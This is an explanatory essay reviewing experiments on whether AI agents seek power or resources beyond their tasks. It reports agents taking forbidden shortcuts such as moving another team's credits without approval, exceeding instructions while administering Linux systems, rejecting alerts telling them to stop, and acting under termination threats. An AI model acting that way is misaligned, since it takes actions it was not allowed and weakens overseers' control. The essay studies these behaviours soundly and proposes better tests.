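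A later test used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent can easily destroy patterns of living cells. A single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from screens the agent saw while moving at random, was enough to reduce this damage. Across four kinds of level, the agent did between 28% and about 75% as much damage as an agent trained on the main task alone.

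Turner also tried an auxiliary goal that was a random combination of what was on the screen. On levels where the task was to remove red cells, this goal didn't reduce the damage, while the goal the network derived reduced it by a quarter. The choice of goal therefore mattered more than it had in the small worlds, though neither goal resembled a user's request. Turner speculated that a few goals related to the agent's work, such as handling vases and cleaning, would make it careful about the right things, but these experiments didn't test that.

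In all this work, the designer deliberately makes the agent care about its options. The results show which options a given distribution leads the agent to protect, but not whether an agent with an ordinary task would start protecting its options by itself.

### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured POWER directly in worlds with two agents, one standing for a person and the other for a powerful AI system. The person learned the best strategy for each of many random goals, and the AI then learned the best response to each of those fixed strategies. In a maze with 31 squares, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated and they could pass through each other.

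The goal distribution strongly affected this result. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their goals were independent, about zero when they had the same goal about a fifth of the time and independent goals otherwise, and exactly 1 when their goals were identical.

"Independent goals" also had an unusual meaning here. Each agent's reward was a separate random number for every pair of positions, so every step the AI took gave the person a completely new set of rewards. People's goals are rarely like that. If each agent had cared only about its own position, and they could still pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would have depended on where the other stood. The correlation across all pairs of positions would then have been zero, so the conflict in this version of the maze came entirely from the choice of goals.

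Harris then stopped the agents from sharing a square, so they could physically block each other. This increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, and the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the person in a dead-end corridor. It reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both preferred to keep their distance. Agents with more realistic goals could still block each other, but an AI that cared only about its own position would gain much less from trapping someone. Harris describes the findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

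### Measuring control without naming a goal

POWER is impractical to compute for a language agent working on the web. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions tell us about what happens later. For a given state, it is the average of

log [ P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) ]

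If the agent's actions make no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero.

The method estimates empowerment from written records of what agents saw and did. It converts the text into numerical representations, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same. It then trains one score for how well a later observation fits the current one, and another for how well it fits the current observation and action together. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can be computed directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

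Those figures describe the accuracy of the estimates. Song and colleagues also report that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance, both in the games and in two more realistic settings, WebArena, where agents do tasks on websites, and τ-bench, where they use software tools. When the researchers made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, empowerment and average reward both fell.

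This supports the idea that capable agents have more control over what happens, but it doesn't show that they take more control than their tasks need. The theory behind the measure also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over states. The formula contains no goals, but the researchers prompted the agents with goals to produce the behaviour it measures, so the mix of prompts can affect the result.

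Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four doors and always goes to the room the user names. If users ask for the four rooms equally often, the agent's empowerment over the next step is 2 bits. If 97% of requests are for one room and 1% for each of the others, its empowerment is about 0.24 bits. The agent and the building are the same in both cases, and every request succeeds. Low empowerment can therefore mean that users want the same thing most of the time.

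### Changing the instruction

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted actions. A language model judges whether each written answer expresses that kind of reasoning.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same scenarios to 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The first version, trained on example answers, gave answers of this kind in 25.0% of scenarios. The rate rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it peaked at 46.1% and then fell to 11.8% in the final version. Only the training differed between versions, so it accounts for this fourfold range.

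To see whether wording mattered, Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario by whether it used harmful language, served a social good or presented people as an obstacle. Together these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The scenarios also differed in many other ways, so this is only a rough guide to what would happen if one instruction became more ambitious. The scores are also uncertain, because a second judging model agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. The scores cover only what the model wrote, and none of its answers gave it control of anything.

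*Instrumental Choices* tests the question more directly because its agents act and it changes one condition at a time. Ten models each did seven office and computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without approval. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%). The table gives the rates for seven of the eight conditions, with 210 runs in each.

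| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Critical, with the agent's own existence at stake | 1.4% |
| Rules left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route, which raises what the agent can gain from the shortcut, made a clear difference, but describing success as critical to try to raise a request's stakes did not. This fits the earlier arithmetic for ordinary requests, since agents completed 98.9% of tasks with the official route open and so had almost nothing to gain from the shortcut.

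Higher stakes shouldn't change what an agent with a single goal does, since they only rescale its rewards. An agent that weighs its task against the rules might act differently when the stakes are higher, and this experiment can't rule that out. Agents took only four shortcuts in the baseline and four when success was critical, so the experiment could easily have missed a doubling of the true rate. The tasks were also equally ambitious in every condition, so an agent told that the cloud budget was critical still had the same budget to balance.

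When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless reduced its use from 8.1% to 0.5%, so usefulness clearly mattered. This is the best evidence here that agents take such actions because they help with the task. Even so, when the shortcut was the only way to finish, the agents left it unused in more than four fifths of runs. The models also differed widely, with two Gemini models accounting for 57 of the 86 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none.

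### Overreach on routine work

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions even on tasks with no ambitious goal. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer, with jobs such as configuring a service or creating a user account. They counted an action as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required.

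A judging model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks and found no missed cases in it. Threatening the agents with termination if they failed too many tests didn't raise the overall rate, which was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% without it.

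In one part of the study, the researchers changed the goal by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, expand its role and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, which confirms that it can detect obvious cases. This result provides little evidence about instrumental convergence, because the instruction made power the goal itself rather than a means to something else.

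Overreach was more common in tasks that took more turns. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Part of this gap arises because an agent that takes four times as many turns has about four times as many chances to overreach. But the rate was nearly nine times as high, which suggests that difficulty matters too. Comparing attempts at the same task gave a similar result, so the gap wasn't only due to some tasks being both long and tempting.

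Many of these cases look more like persistence or confusion than a general tendency to seek power. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its job, saw the name of the next one in a queue and started it without waiting for instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its score to such errors. When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell below the threshold for termination, it went back to repair earlier failures and openly said why. That is closer to self-preservation, but the agent did it by completing more of its assigned work.

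A case from *Instrumental Choices* helps separate the two explanations. One agent was still 500 credits short of its budget after trying the permitted savings. It took exactly 500 credits from another team without the required approval. An agent gathering resources for future needs would have had a reason to take more. Of the 83 shortcuts that a review of the records supported, 74 came after the agent had tried the official route.

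Persistence can still be dangerous, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish a small job might break a more important one to finish a large job. Persistence also fits instrumental convergence in a limited way, since the agents took credits and permissions. But the theory implies that agents will seek more of these when having more would further their goals.

Refusing to stop is similarly hard to interpret. In *SysAdmin*, the researchers sometimes sent a security alert telling the agent to abandon its work, with a code it could check against its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Their stated reason was that the alert might be fake, and the study counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. An agent trying to keep running could give the same reason, so a better test would compare refusals on finished and unfinished jobs.

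### The comparison still needed

None of these experiments keeps the agent, tools, permissions and opportunities the same while changing only how many resources the request gives the agent a use for. A simple test could use a trading agent. Researchers would ask it to earn $100 and stop in one group of runs, and to earn as much as possible by Friday in another. In both groups, the agent would have the same forbidden way to borrow more capital. Researchers would mainly measure how much extra capital it took and whether it kept any after finishing the work.

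The experiment would also need a version in which extra capital was useless. If the open-ended request increased borrowing only when capital was useful, the agent probably borrowed because the capital helped. If it increased borrowing in both versions, the wording might just have made the agent bolder.

When rates are low, such a test needs many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, an experimenter would need about 1,140 runs of each request, more than five times as many as each condition had in *Instrumental Choices*. Detecting a much larger effect would take far fewer runs.

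An experimenter would have to test ambitious requests separately, in large numbers, and then weight the results by how often each kind of request appears in the usage log, because a random sample from the log could contain too few ambitious requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is ambitious, and agents overreach on 50% of ambitious requests and 1% of ordinary ones. The overall rate would be about 1.05%, and ordinary requests would account for 95% of the cases of overreach. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one ambitious request, too few to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 5%.
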